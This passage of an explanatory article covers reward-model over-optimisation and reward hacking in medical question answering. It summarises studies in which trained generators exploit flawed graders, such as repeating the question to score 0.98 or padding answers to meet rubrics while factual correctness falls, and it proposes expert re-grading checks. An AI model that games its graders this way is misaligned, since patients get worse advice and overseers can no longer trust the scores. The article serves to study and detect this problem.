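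where α describes the initial benefit and β how quickly it erodes. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best number of candidates is about 1,400. If β doubles to 0.4, it is only 12. Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-*n* formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not help, but using four times as much new data helped substantially. A larger generator gained less from the optimisation and over-optimised by about the same amount. Penalising the KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early, although this may depend on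 the training settings.

Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes. One is noise. If the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the share of a rise in score that reflects true quality is

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind reduces the gain but never makes it negative. A fall in quality must have another cause, and the researchers mainly attribute it to answers that are unlike the training material. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers are very long.

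The experiment used preferences instead of grades of correctness. Its gold model stood in for people, so the curves leave out any harm from errors in the labels.

### When over-optimisation appears

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt, so larger datasets covered more prompts. They then used the proxies to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

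The highest gold score reachable by selection grew with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. By this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 6,000 improves the score as much as going from 6,000 to about 85,000. A formula with ln *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but returns diminish quickly under both formulas. Aouad and colleagues also proved, in a simplified model, that the useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. A project with a few hundred graded answers should therefore be wary of choosing among hundreds of candidates.

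The type of grading error matters as well as the amount of data. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the generator can learn to trigger make its performance plateau or collapse. In one experiment it describes, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the generator still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with correct rewards. In another, a grader approved any answer containing the word "python", and the generator's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

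A reward model's test accuracy is only a rough guide to whether training with it will improve the generator or make it worse. The survey cites an experiment in which graders that were at most 81% accurate left the generator worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But in another experiment, replacing a rule-based checker with a far more accurate checker added only 0.8 points to the trained generator's accuracy.

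### A weak and a strong grader in medicine

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed this process on medical questions. They trained copies of a small generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on rubric scores from either a weak prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both judges with the majority verdict of three leading models from different companies. Before training began, the weak judge agreed with that majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong one on 92.1%.

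Every 25 steps, the researchers examined the criteria for which the generator had newly earned credit. With the weak judge, all three reference models rejected 39% of these new credits at the start and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge had wrongly credited only 10.3% of all criteria before training, so that test result was a poor indicator of the errors that emerged during training. On HealthBench, the generator trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its score from the weak judge kept rising. The generator trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

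Overall quality declined even with the strong judge. The reference models preferred the trained generator's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original generator's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, so adding material was usually the easiest way to gain points. Although no clinician compared the answers and the reference models may share some biases, a drop in factual correctness is a bad sign in medicine.

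Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using another judge. The generator writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the generator learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four training runs, two medical and two scientific, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the reference score.

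### A medical verifier that rewarded repeated questions

Qiu, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Training Medical QA Models Based on Mixed Rewards*, describe a cruder failure. In preliminary experiments, a generator trained only on the scores of a 3-billion-parameter medical verifier learned to repeat the question. One question described a dark, hairy patch on a young man's chest and asked for the diagnosis, which was Becker's naevus. Copying the question scored 0.98, even though developers train such verifiers to compare answers with a reference answer.

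The researchers replaced the verifier with two simpler rewards, one for multiple-choice questions and one for open questions, and mixed both kinds of question in training. A multiple-choice answer scored 1 if it matched the key and 0 otherwise. An open answer was scored by its Jaccard similarity to the reference answer, which is the number of words the two share divided by the number of distinct words across both. An answer that repeats the question now scores close to zero. However, "Administer intravenous normal saline" also scores zero against the reference "IV NS", even though they mean the same thing.

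The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the third row, word overlap counted as 1 if it was at least 0.6 and as 0 otherwise. In the last row, a different reward model scored the open answers. GPT-4o graded the answers to the 1,000 open test questions.

| Training | Multiple-choice average | Open questions | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 49.4% | 70 |
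| Multiple-choice only | 69.8% | 54.0% | 50 |
| Mixed, word overlap | 71.3% | 54.4% | 7 |
| Mixed, reward model | 71.2% | 60.1% | 368 |

Training on the mixed set improved results on multiple-choice questions, but that set was also almost twice as large. On open questions, training with word-overlap scores improved on multiple-choice training by only 0.4 points. Training with the reward model seems to have worked much better, but Qiu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favoured the long answers this produced. No expert graded a sample, so the improvement could be real, an effect of length, or both.

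Penalties for specific tricks have had mixed results. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, penalised medical answers that skipped the required reasoning or put it in the wrong place. On questions from a different collection, the rate of these violations fell from 45% to 20% for one small model but rose from 32% to 36% for another. Each test had only 200 questions, and violations were counted with rules similar to those used to set the penalties.

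### A clinician's check of heart advice

In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter generator on questions about the heart, using GPT-OSS-120B to judge which rubric criteria each answer met. A clinician graded answers after the training. Partial credit was essential because only 21 of 6,000 training answers met the whole rubric. If only those had earned a reward, most groups of answers would have given the generator nothing to learn from.

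Training raised accuracy on 500 heart-related HealthBench questions from 36.2% to 50.2%. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the increase may come from answers that exploit the judge's mistakes.

The clinician reviewed 56 of the trained generator's answers and found 34 (60.7%) clinically acceptable, with a 95% confidence interval of 47.6% to 72.4%. Including answers with only minor problems raised the share to 76.8%. The answers scored 3.84 out of 5 for clinical correctness but 2.64 for awareness of context, often because they failed to ask for missing information. The clinician flagged just one incorrect fact.

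The abstract reports that fewer than 2% of answers were unsafe, because the clinician rated one answer unsafe. But the clinician also judged that eight answers (14.3%) carried a serious or life-threatening risk if someone acted on them without further medical advice. Five answers failed to refer a patient for emergency care.

Only one clinician, a co-author of the article, reviewed the answers, so the review can't show how much clinicians would disagree. Ahmadi and colleagues call it preliminary and are organising a larger one. The clinician also saw no answers from the untrained generator, so the review can't show whether training improved the advice. The article doesn't compare the judge's score with the clinician's grade for each answer. It notes that the 60.7% is higher than the automatic accuracy of 50.2%, but these figures are based on different standards and different sets of answers.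 The review would have been much more informative if the clinician had also graded 56 answers from the untrained generator to the same questions, unlabelled and mixed in with the others.

### Checking the scores in use

All these problems would show up if experts regularly graded answers from the working system. The table lists the checks a hospital or developer could make.

| Check | What it would reveal |
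|---|---|
| Experts re-grade a random sample of the answers shown to users | The actual error rate after selection and filtering |
| Experts re-grade a random sample of withheld answers | How many good answers the filter discards |
| Experts re-grade the highest-scoring answers | Features that the reward model overrates |
| Developers compare the scores with the new grades | Whether the threshold still works and whether selection has gone too far |
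| Developers test the retrained model on fresh questions | Whether it has improved generally or only on known mistakes |

The experts should see neither the scores nor the reason for choosing each answer, so it helps to mix the samples. The random sample has to be fairly large to detect rare dangerous answers. If experts find no dangerous answer among 300 independent ones, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. Each grade cost about $1.66 in Bologna and colleagues' study. At that price, having one expert grade 300 answers would cost about $500.

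The highest-scoring answers need a separate sample because a random one may contain few of them. If the top 100 answers have an average score of 0.98 but experts approve only 80, the reward model is overrating something, and reading the 20 they rejected may show what. The results should stay separate from the random sample's because the highest-scoring answers are a poor guide to the overall error rate.

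Developers can check whether they are selecting too heavily on the reward model's scores by varying the number of candidate answers and having experts grade the highest-scoring ones. The figures below are invented.

| Candidates per question | Average score of the chosen answer | Approved by experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 86% |
| 25 | 0.96 | 84% |
| 125 | 0.99 | 77% |

Based on the scores alone, developers would choose 125 candidates, but based on the grades they would choose five, which also takes less compute. With 200 questions, the gap between 86% and 84% could easily be due to chance, while a fall to 77% would be fairly strong evidence of over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, developers can compare scores and grades in the same way across versions of the generator saved during training. *Checking the Checkers* similarly recommends reporting a grader's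 error rates on the generator's own answers at the start and end of training.

After recording the results, developers can add the new grades to the training set. They should include both high-scoring answers that experts approved and ones they rejected, or the reward model may learn that every feature of a high-scoring answer is bad. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated retraining on updated feedback reduced over-optimisation, though the gains shrank with each round. Restarting the generator from its original version each time was reliable, but generators restarted from other points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, so it is worth keeping the original version.

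Occasional expert grades can't replace a sound reward model during training. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a perfect grader replaced a faulty one at every tenth step. Training runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse took a perfect grader at every second step, far more often than experts could manage.

Selecting answers cautiously can help between rounds of grading. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-*n* with an imperfect reward model gets worse when *n* is too large, and that a rule allowing for the reward model's uncertainty does not. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a similar result for a simpler rule when the goal is to win pairwise comparisons. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes another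 cautious method that leaves the reward model unchanged. These methods limit the damage from overrated answers, but they can't correct errors in the experts' grading standard.

Each round of retraining also needs some new test questions, preferably recent ones from users, with every answer to them kept out of training.

The whole procedure should be repeated when the generator changes, because a new generator may make different mistakes or write in a style that the reward model scores incorrectly. A change in the clinical guideline requires more work. If the recommended transfusion threshold rose from 7 to 8 g/dL, a reward model trained on the old grades would keep giving high scores to the old advice, and its accuracy on the old test set would still be high. Experts would have to find every question that the change affects and re-grade its answers in both the training and test sets before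 anyone could rely on the scores again.
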